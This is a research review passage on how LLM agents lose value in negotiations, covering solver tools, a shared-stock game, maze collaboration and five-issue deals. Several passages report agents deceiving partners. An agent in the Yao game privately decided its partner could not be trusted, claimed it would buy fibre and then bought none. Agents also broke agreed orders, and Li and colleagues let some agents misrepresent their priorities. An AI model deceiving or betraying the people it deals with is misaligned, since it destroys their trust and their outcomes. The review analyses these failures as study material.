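If bad arithmetic causes the losses, a tool that does the arithmetic should reduce them. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent with such a tool on the campsite problem. The agent made its decisions with GPT-4o and used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to work out what its partner wanted. Both models date from mid-2024.

The tool is a linear-programming solver, a standard program for maximising a weighted sum within given limits. Let $x_k$ be the number of packages of type $k$ that the agent takes, $a_k$ their value to the agent and $b_k$ their estimated value to the partner. The two scores are

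$$S_a = \sum_k a_k x_k, \qquad S_p = \sum_k b_k (3 - x_k),$$

and the solver finds the whole numbers from 0 to 3 that

$$\text{maximise } S_a + (1-\lambda) S_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad 10 \le S_a \le S_{\max}, \quad S_p \ge 5.$$

The language model chooses $\lambda$ and $S_{\max}$. With $\lambda = 0$ the solver gives both sides' points equal weight, and with $\lambda = 1$ it ignores the partner's points except for the minimum of 5. $S_{\max}$ limits how much the agent can demand.

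Suppose food, water and firewood are worth 5, 4 and 3 to the agent and 3, 4 and 5 to the partner, and $S_{\max}$ is 30. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the best solution gives the agent all the food and water and the partner all the firewood, for 27 and 15 points. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the agent also takes one package of firewood, for 30 and 10. Both solutions are exact and on the Pareto frontier, but the second has a total score two points lower and cuts the partner's score by a third. The agent's average $\lambda$ was about 0.9 when the partner had just become greedier and 0.3 when it had become more generous. Choosing $\lambda$ is therefore a decision about how hard to bargain, made before the solver runs.

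The agent runs the solver many times with slightly different settings to produce a list of candidate offers. It then scores each candidate by how likely the partner is to accept it, with weight $\alpha$, and how well it fits a negotiating tactic, with weight $\beta$. The agent also follows fixed rules about when to accept and when to leave. For example, it leaves if the partner makes no concession for three turns in a row.

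Kwon and colleagues compared the agent with a version that lacked the whole framework. They also kept the solver and varied the two weights, which add up to 1. The table gives average points over all negotiations, including failed ones, in which each side gets 5.

| Version | Agent | Partner | Total | Talks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the framework | 20.12 | 16.36 | 36.48 | 4% |
| With the framework | 21.22 | 12.98 | 34.20 | 16% |
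| *Weight on acceptance varied:* | | | | |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 18.70 | 11.65 | 30.35 | 31% |
| $\alpha = 0.15$ | 16.85 | 11.25 | 28.10 | 37% |
| $\alpha = 0.35$ | 23.45 | 11.85 | 35.30 | 11% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 19.80 | 12.94 | 32.74 | 20% |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 18.94 | 15.45 | 34.39 | 14% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 19.88 | 17.25 | 37.13 | 3% |

As its designers intended, the framework raised the agent's average score when the talks ended in agreement, from 20.75 points to 24.31. The partner's average in those agreements fell from 16.83 to 14.50, a loss about two-thirds the size of the agent's gain. The combined total therefore rose slightly, from 37.58 to 38.81, an improvement that a solver could plausibly bring because it finds good trades. But even though the agent had a perfect calculator, the total over all negotiations fell by 2.28 points, because more of them broke down.

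This comparison can't show how much the solver contributed, because the solver was added together with the tactics and the model of the partner. The lower part of the table is more useful for separating the causes. All six versions had the same solver, so better arithmetic can't explain why the proportion of abandoned talks ranged from 3% to 37%, and the total from 37.13 down to 28.10. The differences among the middle rows may be chance, but the gap between the two ends is large. Agents that chose offers only by how likely the partner was to accept them lost far less than agents that gave most of the weight to tactics.

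The results against other partners support the same conclusion. When the researchers told the partner to be greedy, the agent abandoned 85% of the talks. When they told it to be fair, the agent still abandoned 35%, because the partner often stuck to the split it considered fair. The agent got 5 points when it walked away from a fair partner, although it averaged more than 25 in the deals it made with them. These losses come from a hard-line policy that the designers partly wrote into the rules, but an evaluator who saw only the scores could easily mistake them for bad calculation.

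A solver doesn't guarantee that the agent will use its answers well, either. In an example negotiation from Kwon and colleagues, which uses the payoffs above, the list of candidates included a division worth 27 to the agent and 15 to the partner. The agent instead proposed one worth 26 and 14, which is worse for both, because it estimated that the partner was more likely to accept that offer, even though that offer gave the partner one point less. The two sides still eventually agreed on a division worth 23 and 19, which has the highest possible total.

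The solver also needs to know what the partner wants. If the partner's answers are unclear, the agent assumes the partner's priorities are the opposite of its own. This is a bad guess when both sides want the same things most, and an exact calculation based on it will produce bad offers.

Partners without the solver made simpler mistakes. One proposed a division with four packages of food when there were only three. Another turned down an offer worth 19 points to it and proposed one worth 17, which also included a fourth package of food. The agent mistook this error for a sign that it had misunderstood the partner's priorities, and asked about them again.

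To find out how much surplus agents lose through bad arithmetic, researchers would need a more limited tool. One group of agents could negotiate without help, and a second could have a calculator that returns an agent's own score for any division the agent enters. A third could have the calculator and a solver that lists efficient divisions without recommending one. The difference in surplus between the first two groups would measure the loss from bad arithmetic, and the difference between the second and third would measure the loss from failing to find good trades. Even the calculator might affect strategy a little, since an agent that keeps seeing its score may become more ambitious.

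Feedback can have the same double effect as a solver. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) gave buyers feedback based on a score, and the share of talks ending in a deal rose by 19.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14.4 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The score rewards a buyer for paying little, getting the seller to lower the price, and getting the product it wanted, with the largest weight on the last. The buyer only has to subtract the price from the most it would pay, so better arithmetic probably explains little of the increase. The buyer also learns from the feedback that getting the product matters, which is a reason to bargain less hard.

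### When to ask, and what the question gives away

A model that passes a quiz before the talks may still lose track of its payoffs later. In 2024 tests by Kwon and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly identified its lowest-priority campsite item 100% of the time when the prompt contained only the instructions, but 75% of the time when it also included part of the dialogue. Its accuracy on the highest-priority item fell from 100% to 90%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the lowest-priority item fell from 100% to 53.3%, where guessing would score 33%. The payoffs were still in the prompt, so the models could have looked them up.

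As the dialogue got longer, the models became less accurate about their own priorities and more accurate about their partner's. The researchers attribute both changes to the models' focus on the most recent text. The drop was smaller in the job negotiations, where GPT-4's accuracy on its own lowest priority fell from 97.2% to 91.7%. Still, a perfect score before the negotiation is weak evidence that the model knew its payoffs when it rejected an offer in round eight.

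The quiz could be repeated during the talks, but it might then change the negotiation. An agent that has just calculated that an offer is worth 70 points has that number in front of it when it decides whether to accept. Davidson and colleagues found signs of such an effect with the private notes they used to measure their agents. Agents negotiated better when they could see their latest note while writing a message than when they could see no notes. Agents that could see all their earlier notes did worse than those that saw only the latest.

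Researchers can avoid this by copying the conversation at the point they want to test, quizzing the copy and then discarding it. The original agent continues without having seen the quiz. They could also quiz a second group of agents within the live negotiation. If that group loses less surplus than agents that are never quizzed, the questions are helping, which would suggest that some of the original loss came from forgotten or neglected payoffs.

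The wording matters even with a copy, because a question that names an issue can remind the agent of it. Asking the agent to list every issue and the value of each option reveals less.

Correct answers also don't show that the model uses its payoffs when it decides. Kwon and colleagues had models write the next reply in some of the negotiations and found that they tended to agree even to unfair offers, and changing the prompts did not easily stop this. Such a model might correctly report that an unfair offer is worth 12 points to it and still accept. Researchers could test for this by giving copies of an agent the same conversation with final offers of different values. If the agent accepts 12 points as readily as 25, its payoffs are having little effect on its decision, even if it can report them correctly.

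## A shared-resource game: the same model alone and in pairs

A model that knows its payoffs can still lose surplus when it has to reach a deal with another party. If one copy of the model finds the best deal alone but two copies together miss it, poor arithmetic is a less likely explanation. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) built a negotiation game around this comparison in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. They concluded that the interaction causes the trouble, because pairs struggle to form a joint plan, commit to it and carry it out.

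### Ten units of stone

Two agents buy from a common stock of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Wood costs $1 a unit, stone $1.50 and gold $3. Each agent has $18 and may buy at most two of the three materials. Each also has three private projects that turn materials into points, and leftover money is worth nothing. Each agent may send up to five messages, then places its order without seeing the other's. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any material, both get zero. A game has four such rounds. After each round the agents see what the other bought, but not what it earned.

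These are the projects in one of the scenarios:

| Project | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 stone: 9 points | 3 gold: 1 point |
| B | 2 gold and 3 stone: 4 points | 1 wood and 3 stone: 9 points |
| C | 2 gold and 1 wood: 1 point | 2 stone: 4 points |

Either agent could earn 27 points with the whole stock to itself by running its best project three times. That takes 9 stone, so they can't both do it. Yao and colleagues measure the conflict as $M/C$, where $M$ is the highest joint total and $C$ is the sum of what each agent could earn with the stock to itself. Here $M$ is 29 and $C$ is 54, so the ratio is 0.54. Their scenarios have ratios of about 0.5 (strong conflict), 0.8 (mild conflict) and 1.0 (no conflict, because both agents can reach their maximum at once).

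| Stone ordered by each | First agent | Second agent | Total | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 | 100% |
| 6 and 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 | 93% |
| 5 and 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 | 76% |
| 10 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Reaching the best total leaves one agent with almost nothing, but the prompt told each agent to maximise its own reward, not the total. An agent that refuses 2 points and insists on 4 stone is bargaining sensibly, yet the round counts as a failure to reach the optimum. The 6–4 split is also on the Pareto frontier. Another scenario with strong conflict is less lopsided, with an 11–10 division of the points reaching the best total.

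Over several rounds, a pair could share the prize by taking turns. Getting 27 points in one round and 2 in the next gives each agent an average of 14.5 per round, while a 6–4 split with alternating roles gives 13.5. The agents hardly ever took turns. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed between consecutive rounds 16.3% of the time, and the lead alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of games. The agents may not have thought of taking turns, or neither may have trusted the other enough to accept the smaller payoff first.

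### Perfect alone, by selection

Yao and colleagues kept a scenario only if every model in the main experiment solved it alone, with full information, at the first attempt, so the solo score is 100% by construction. This rules out scenarios that are too hard for the models, but the models can still make other errors of comprehension.

One success doesn't show that a model is reliable. A model that solves a certain kind of scenario four times out of five has an 80% chance of passing the filter, and it will still fail one in five of the scenarios it passed on a rerun. Repeated solo runs on the selected scenarios would give a fairer baseline.

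The solo model also has no conversation to follow, whereas a negotiator must find its payoffs among proposals, counter-proposals and the results of earlier rounds. In the campsite quizzes, GPT-4 made more mistakes about its own priorities when the prompt included part of the dialogue. The newer models here may cope better, but we can't tell from scenarios solved without a dialogue. A better control would copy the conversation just before the agents place their orders, add the partner's projects, and ask the model for the best joint plan. If the model failed, the length of the conversation would be a likely cause.

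The goals also differ, since the solo model searches for the highest joint total while the negotiator is told to look after its own interests. Self-interest may therefore explain part of the gap between them.

### Less conflict, smaller losses

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, all at least nine months old by December 2026. Yao and colleagues ran 720 games, covering all six pairings of these models at the three levels of conflict. In some games the agents kept the same partner and projects, and in others one agent's memory restarted each round, the projects changed, or both. The table shows efficiency, the pair's total reward as a share of the best possible total.

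| Pair | Strong conflict | Mild conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| Claude with GPT | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT with Qwen | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen with Claude | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% |

Pairs need to talk to do this well. Under strong conflict, copies of a model averaged 18.0% efficiency when they had to place their orders without any messages and 63.2% when they could talk. With no conflict, they averaged 56.8% without messages and 87.2% with them. Even agents with compatible interests need to talk, because there may be several good plans and they have to choose parts of the same one.

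The no-conflict column is the most useful for separating causes. Without conflict, an agent can reach its maximum without taking anything from its partner, so holding out gains it nothing, although it doesn't know this when the talks begin. Copies of GPT-5 mini still lost 6.0% of the best total, copies of Claude 8.9% and copies of Qwen 23.9%. Under strong conflict, the losses were 31.8%, 36.3% and 43.2%. Hard bargaining could explain some of the additional 19 to 27 percentage points, but so could mistakes, since a careless order is more likely to ruin the round when both agents want the same material.

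In no-conflict games, pairs of Qwen agents sometimes settled on an allocation that was feasible but below the best total. They repeated that allocation in 31 of 51 cases when both agents remembered the earlier rounds, but in only 5 of 24 when one agent's memory restarted each round. This wasn't hard bargaining, since at least one agent could have earned more without the other earning less. The agents seem to have stuck with a plan because it had worked before.

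Under strong conflict, every mixed pair did at least as well as either of its models did when paired with a copy of itself. If the main problem were that models misjudge their own payoffs, a mixed pair should usually perform somewhere between the two same-model pairs. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help, which makes sense in a game where identical agents may both claim the stone or both back away from it.

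### Showing each side the other's projects

To find out how much of the loss comes from hidden information, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games in which both agents' prompts listed all six projects. They paired Qwen with GPT-5 mini, which they call the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, though by their own figures the pairing of Qwen and Claude did worse.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
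|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds in which orders exceeded the stock | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds that reached the best total | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor allocations repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Equal splits that fell short of the best total | 5.0% | 1.7% |

Yao and colleagues interpret the last three rows to mean that agents fall back on equal splits because they don't know what the other needs. In their view, having this information stops agents from defaulting to equal splits, but it doesn't help them reach the optimum and makes them more likely to stay with a poor plan. They infer that the remaining shortfall must come from the interaction.

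The stone scenario suggests another reading. Suppose a pair that would have ordered too much stone sees both project lists and agrees on 6 and 4. Its efficiency rises from 0% to 93%, but the round still doesn't count as optimal. If the agents keep that split in the next round, the researchers count them as repeating a poor allocation, even though it is on the Pareto frontier and the total can rise only if one agent accepts 2 points. The results under strong conflict fit this reading. Efficiency rose from 74.0% to about 81%, while the share of optimal rounds fell from 31.9% to 27.5%.

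This explanation fails when there is no conflict, because both agents can then get their maximum, and a plan that falls short has no advantage for either. Across the main experiment, pairs in no-conflict games repeated 46.0% of their poor but feasible allocations, compared with 28.3% under strong conflict. This is better evidence for Yao and colleagues' conclusion than the overall rise to 46.7% in the transparency test, which includes both defensible compromises and plans that helped neither agent. The share of optimal rounds in no-conflict games also fell when the projects were visible, from 69.4% to 64.4%, but with about 160 rounds in each condition, that could easily be chance.

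In a smaller test of 12 games, the agents could also see each other's reward functions, and 64.6% of rounds reached the best total. Twelve games is a very small sample, but if the result holds up, understanding the partner's incentives better would close some of the gap that the researchers attribute to interaction.

### Forgotten agreements and broken ones

In 15.7% of all rounds, the agents ordered more than was in stock and got nothing. Often they had just agreed on a plan that would have worked.

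In one game with the stone scenario, a Qwen agent offered to take 6 stone and leave 4. Its partner, Claude, checked that this added up to 10, agreed and ordered 4. The Qwen agent then calculated that 10 stone would let it run its best project three times for 27 points, and ordered all 10. Both got zero. The Qwen agent's last message encouraged Claude to focus on wood "and the remaining stone", although no stone remained.

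The Qwen agent was clearly trying to get more than its share. But Claude had said that it would buy 4 stone, so ordering 10 could only reduce 18 points to zero. That doesn't fit a hard-line strategy, because no better deal was available in that round. The order might have been meant to pressure Claude into conceding later, but the agent's private notes contained no such plan. The most likely explanation is a mixture of greed and a failure to work out how much stock Claude's order would leave.

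When a plan uses up the whole stock of a material, an agent can gain by breaking the plan only if its partner takes less than agreed. Excess orders right after an agreement therefore look more like mistakes than calculated betrayals. An agent that cheated competently would break agreements that left some stock unused, and those rounds would end with a valid result.

In another game, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner, GPT-5 mini, 8 stone and 2 wood, which would have given each of them 9 points. The partner accepted. The first agent then ordered 2 stone and 10 wood, hoping for 18 points, and orders for wood exceeded the stock by 2. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and write that the agent never refers to the agreement in its notes. But the agent does assume there that its partner took 5 to 8 stone "as discussed", so it apparently remembered what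 they had agreed about stone and forgot what they had agreed about wood.

A third case looks deliberate. An agent wrote in its notes that its partner had lied in the previous round and couldn't be trusted. It told the partner that it was leaning towards fibre, one of the materials in that game, and then bought none. If its notes reflect its real reasons, this was retaliation or deception. Yet Yao and colleagues use the case to illustrate "agreement abandonment", a label they interpret mainly as a failure to remember and keep commitments.

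They had two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, label what happened in each of the 2,880 rounds:

| Label | All rounds | Best total reached | Below the best total | Orders exceeded stock | Agreement with human raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible beliefs about the rules or needs | 21.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% | 38.8% | 0.53 |
| Agreement abandoned | 17.1% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 41.7% | 0.63 |
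| Retreat from a valuable plan | 32.6% | 11.9% | 66.4% | 32.8% | 0.70 |
| Misunderstanding repaired | 23.8% | 29.5% | 25.7% | 0.9% | 0.30 |
| Threats | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 0.79 |

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The values come from 40 rounds, and human raters found an abandoned agreement in only eight of them, so the 0.63 is a rough estimate.

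The main problem is how Yao and colleagues define abandonment, and a more accurate rater would not solve it. They count an agent as abandoning an agreement if it makes a specific public commitment and then acts against it without warning. This covers forgetting, miscalculating and cheating, so the 41.7% is their combined share of the rounds with excessive orders. Yao and colleagues leave separating out rational defection to future work.

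The retreats are better evidence against hard bargaining. In two-thirds of the rounds that fell short of the best total without exceeding the stock, the judge found that an agent had given up a valuable plan because it feared a conflict or another failure. In one example, two agents each wanted 6 of the 10 stone and settled on 5 each without comparing what the alternatives would earn. The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because the judge saw each round's efficiency and the label applies only to cautious, low-value outcomes. But threats were rare, even though the prompt's sample reply showed an agent planning to bluff. Both findings suggest that these agents lost at least as much by giving way too early as by holding out.

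To distinguish forgetting from defection, the researchers could copy an agent just before it places its order and ask the copy what the two sides had agreed. If the copy states the plan correctly and the original still orders more than agreed, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. They could also score both agents on the joint total, so that neither gains from taking the other's share.

### Pairs with nothing to fight over

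*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of agents with a shared goal, finding the way out of a six-by-six maze. Each agent has a map with about half of the squares hidden, and together the maps show every square. The agents must agree on every move. They succeed or fail together, so neither has a motive to bargain hard, although models sometimes withhold help even when they would lose nothing by helping.

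The researchers tested 32 models in three ways: alone with the full map of a maze, alone with both half-maps, and with a copy of themselves, each holding one half-map. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps. Nearly all did worse in pairs than alone. The drop in pairs was especially large for distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5's performance barely dropped, and its few recorded failures on these mazes came from software that misread its answers.

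A pair of Grok 3 agents shows how such a loss can arise. One gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. This mix-up is an interaction failure, because one agent misinterpreted the other's words. The first agent also made a comprehension error when it told its partner that a square hidden on its own map was open.

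The opening message matters a great deal. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a second copy of the weak model took its place, and that message recovered much of the loss. At that point o3 had seen only half of the map, so it couldn't have given away the route. It explained how to number the squares and asked for the missing information. The weak models could evidently do much of the task once o3 had set up the conversation.

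Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the comparison to 32 tasks and 11 models. For a model $M$ and a task $T$, they define the loss as

$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M,T) - s_{\text{pair}}(M,T),$$

where $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the model's average score alone with all the information, and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies that each have part of it. Scores run from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy, so its tax was 0.062.

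The researchers also gave one agent the same two partial views that the pair received. This control separates the difficulty of combining the views from the difficulty of doing so with a partner:

| Tasks | One agent, full information | One agent, both partial views | Two copies | Average loss as a share of the solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44.3% |
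| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 23.6% |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15.3% |

On the spatial tasks, the total loss is 0.322. Combining the views accounts for 0.049 of this, and working with a partner accounts for the other 0.273, or 85%. In the other two groups, working with a partner accounts for 86% and 80% of the loss.

Stronger models lost less. The weakest lost about half of their solo score, while copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better together than alone on the constraint tasks. None of the 11 models is among the strongest of December 2026, so today's best models probably lose less than the 28% average.

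Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the pairs' prompts. Agents had to give the source of every fact, ask their partner a specific question, write down the combined information before proposing an answer, and recalculate the answer before accepting it. This closed 38.3% of the gap, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and raised the average pair score by 0.079. In a comparison over 31 of the tasks, the gain was only 0.037. The pairs took slightly fewer turns with the new prompt, so they didn't improve just by talking longer.

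Sun and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a reasoning deficit would not respond to such a simple fix. Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps in the campsite quizzes was just as simple, and it fixed bad arithmetic. One of the four instructions here also tells the agents to recalculate. In one of the maze failures, a DeepSeek agent drew a map with a wall at a certain square and, in the same message, described that square as open. This is a comprehension error, but it happened during a conversation, so it counts towards the tax.

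Together, the two studies make it very plausible that some of the loss in Yao and colleagues' game comes from interaction, since pairs lose a lot even when neither agent has anything to hold out for. They don't show how large that share is under strong conflict. They also don't separate mistakes about what a partner means from mistakes a model makes because it is in a long conversation.

### When one agent does as well as six

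A solo run can also show whether a benchmark needs negotiation at all. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) created a widely used game in which six parties negotiate over a harbour sports complex. The game has five issues and 720 possible deals. Each party has a private score for every option and a minimum it will accept. The developer, SportCo, makes the final proposal. The proposal passes if at least five parties reach their minimums, including SportCo and one other party with a veto.

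*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) also had SportCo play alone. It had its own scores and the public rules but received nothing from the other parties. With GPT-4o mini, the full group found an acceptable deal in 80% of games. SportCo alone did so in 80% of games when the model had six attempts to refine its proposal, and in 90% when it had one. Each figure comes from only ten games, so the difference isn't meaningful, but the talks added little in these games.

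There are two reasons for this. First, much of what the parties want is easy to guess from the rules. For example, the Environmental League will likely oppose permanent damage to wildlife. Second, the other parties have almost no power. The software votes for them and accepts any deal that meets their minimum, so they can't hold out for more and can only try to influence SportCo's proposal.

The result depends on the prompt and on the game. With a different prompt, GPT-4o mini (2024) succeeded in 70% of group games and 30% of solo games. When the researchers told an agent to be greedy, Qwen 2.5 32B (2024) succeeded in 30% of group games and no solo games. Conversation can therefore help in this benchmark, but we can't tell from a good score whether it did.

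Once the players reach an acceptable deal, there is also little surplus left to find. García and colleagues count 77 acceptable deals in the basic version of the game, and 62 of them are on the Pareto frontier, so the main task is to find any acceptable deal rather than improve one. This is less true of another version, where only 34 of 89 acceptable deals are on the frontier.

A second reproduction, by Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested a simple program with no language model. Each party takes the current proposal and changes issues in its own favour, one at a time in random order, until the proposal meets its minimum score. The program satisfied at least five parties in 63% of games and all six in 47%, compared with 75% and 10% for GPT-4o. This shows that the parties can often reach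 a deal without arguments, persuasion or any model of the other parties. It doesn't show that they don't need to exchange information, because the program, unlike SportCo alone, uses every party's private scores.

The same researchers found that the ranking of models changes from game to game. Mistral Small succeeded in 80% of games in the basic version but in none in another version, where Qwen 2.5 72B succeeded in 80%. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% depending on the reasoning steps in the prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also corrected scoring bugs, including one that counted an earlier proposal as SportCo's last when its actual last proposal was invalid.

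The solo runs in the two games measure different things because the lone agents have different information. In Yao and colleagues' game, the solo model sees both sides' projects, so its score is a ceiling that a perfect pair could reach. In the six-party game, SportCo alone sees only its own scores, so its result is a floor that any useful conversation should beat. An experiment on interaction needs a wide gap between floor and ceiling. With strong conflict, Yao and colleagues' pairs score 18.0% without talking and could reach 100%, so conversation could make a large difference. In the basic six-party game, the gap depends on the prompt. With one prompt, GPT-4o mini succeeds in at least 80% of games without hearing from anybody, so conversation can add little. It can add much more with the other prompt, where the model succeeds alone in only 30% of games.

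## Five-issue deals: reading the other side's interests

Two negotiators who know their own payoffs and don't hold out for more can still sign a poor deal because each is wrong about what the other wants. Psychologists found this in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments in which two parties want the same thing, fail to realise it, and settle for something both like less. In a recorded talk, *Negotiating the sweet spot*, Thompson (2021) says that 40% of people don't notice when they completely agree with someone.

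The buyer of machine parts misjudges its partner if it offers South as a concession because it wrongly assumes that the seller wants it. The buyer can still answer every question about its own table correctly. With a calculator, it would only confirm that it loses 10 points by choosing South, which it already accepts as necessary for agreement. An evaluator can expose the error only by asking what the buyer thinks is in the seller's table.

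Thompson and Hastie (1990) distinguished two such mistakes in *Social perception in negotiation*. In a fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes that the other side ranks the issues the same way, and so sees no useful trades. In an incompatibility error, a negotiator assumes a conflict on an issue where both sides want the same outcome. The two errors appeared unrelated in the study's data, so a negotiator who avoids one may still make the other.

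### An average deal and a random one

In September 2026, Li and colleagues looked for these mistakes in language models. They generated 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supplier contract with five issues and five options per issue. Each scenario therefore had $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible packages, few enough for a program to score them all and find the exact Pareto frontier. Agents from two model families played 160 negotiations, with the families swapping sides. On each turn, an agent sent a message and a complete package, and said whether it accepted its partner's last package.

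Every scenario had the same structure: two tradeable issues, one issue on which the sides had equal and opposite interests, one compatible issue, and one that hardly mattered. Here is an invented job offer with that structure. On each issue, a side earns the full points shown if it gets its favourite option, and loses a quarter of them for each step away from it.

| Issue | Employer's points | Candidate's points | Do they want the same option? | Best joint total |
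|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 35 | 15 | No | 35 |
| Remote work | 15 | 35 | No | 35 |
| Salary | 25 | 25 | No | 25 |
| Office | 20 | 20 | Yes | 40 |
| Parking | 5 | 5 | No | 5 |

The best joint total is 140. Suppose the two sides meet in the middle on everything except the office, where they end up one step away from the option they both want. Each gets 55 points, comfortably above its no-deal payoff of 30, and nobody has been stubborn. But the total is 110, so they have lost 21% of the joint value. (As a share of the surplus beyond the no-deal payoffs, the loss is 30 points out of 80, or 37.5%.)

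The models reached agreement in 96.2% of negotiations, after an average of six turns. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and only one of the 154 deals was on the frontier. The models missed the best option on the compatible issue in 76.6% of deals.

To judge these figures, Li and colleagues calculated the average result over all the packages that both sides would accept. Two agents would get this result on average if they proposed packages at random and rejected only those below their own no-deal payoffs. They would have to read their own tables correctly but would not need to know anything about what their partner wanted.

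| Measure | Models' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best option on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Random acceptable deals are a much better baseline than zero because they already capture 76% of the joint value. Without that comparison, a benchmark score of almost 80% would look respectable. Compared scenario by scenario, the models beat the random packages by 3.7 percentage points of joint value, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 5.1. They therefore closed about 15% of the gap between a random acceptable deal and a perfect one. On the other two measures, the difference from chance was too small to detect.

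The frontier figure is less damning than it looks, because very few packages are on the frontier. In the invented job offer, only 49 of the 3,125 packages are, and moving the office by one step takes any of them off it. In Li and colleagues' scenarios too, a deal that misses the compatible issue can't be on the frontier, because both sides would gain from fixing it. This excludes 118 of the 154 deals. But of the 36 deals that got the compatible issue right, 35 were still off the frontier, so the agents nearly always missed some other improvement as well.

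### What could make an agent give up an option it wants?

Hard bargaining is a poor explanation for losses on the compatible issue. Neither side gains by resisting an option that it wants itself, unless it pretends to dislike the option so that it can "concede" it in return for something else. Li and colleagues told the agents in some negotiations to describe their priorities truthfully, and explicitly allowed those in the other negotiations to misrepresent them. The pairs told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the joint value, and the pairs allowed to misrepresent lost 21.6%. The interval for the 2.1-point difference runs from −0.8 to 4.8, so deception might have added nothing to the loss, and it probably accounts for less than a quarter of it.

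This comparison doesn't rule out stubbornness, since an honest agent can also refuse to make concessions. The high agreement rate and short talks are better evidence against stubbornness.

It is harder to rule out that an agent misread its own table. If both agents opened with their favorite package, their first offers would name the same option on the compatible issue, and they would only have to keep it. In 118 deals they settled on a different option. An agent may have moved away from the shared option because it thought the partner wanted something else, or because it was conceding a little on every issue regardless of what the partner wanted. Or it may have read its own row backwards and asked for the wrong option from the start. Li and colleagues asked many questions about what the partner wanted but none about what a package was worth to the agent itself.

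The recorded offers could help settle this. An agent that starts with its own best option and later drops it has probably read its table correctly. If an agent never asks for its best option, the obvious next step is a comprehension check.

### Questions about a frozen transcript

Li and colleagues questioned a language model about each completed transcript. This model, which I will call the reader, saw the transcript, the list of issues and a private payoff table. It had to name the partner's top priority, rank the partner's issues, identify any compatible ones and estimate the partner's no-deal payoff. Keeping the transcript fixed let the researchers change one other thing at a time and see whether the reader's answers changed.

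| Version of the question | Partner's top priority named correctly | Compatible issue spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Reader addressed as the negotiator | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| Reader addressed as an outside analyst | 53.8% | 35.0% |
| Analyst whose own table has the partner's weights | 66.6% | 34.1% |
| Analyst whose own table has opposed weights | 51.6% | 35.3% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% | 36.2% |
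| Partner's messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% | 39.4% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% | 34.1% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% | 34.1% |

From the transcripts, the reader identified the top priority in just over half of the cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was nearly the same when it was right (0.537) as when it was wrong (0.520), so confidence did not help identify the errors.

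The two analysts with swapped tables had identical evidence about the partner, so answers based only on that evidence would have been the same. But their accuracy was 15.0 percentage points higher when their own priorities matched the partner's (interval 10.9 to 19.1). They were evidently filling gaps in the evidence with their own priorities. This is a problem in a negotiation, and especially in this one, because the two sides' top priorities differed in every scenario.

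It is less clear how much harm the habit does. Every version of the question gave the reader a payoff table, so there is no neutral result to compare with. The experiment shows that a matching table helps, but to find out how much an ordinary, non-matching table hurts, the researchers would have to question a reader with no stake.

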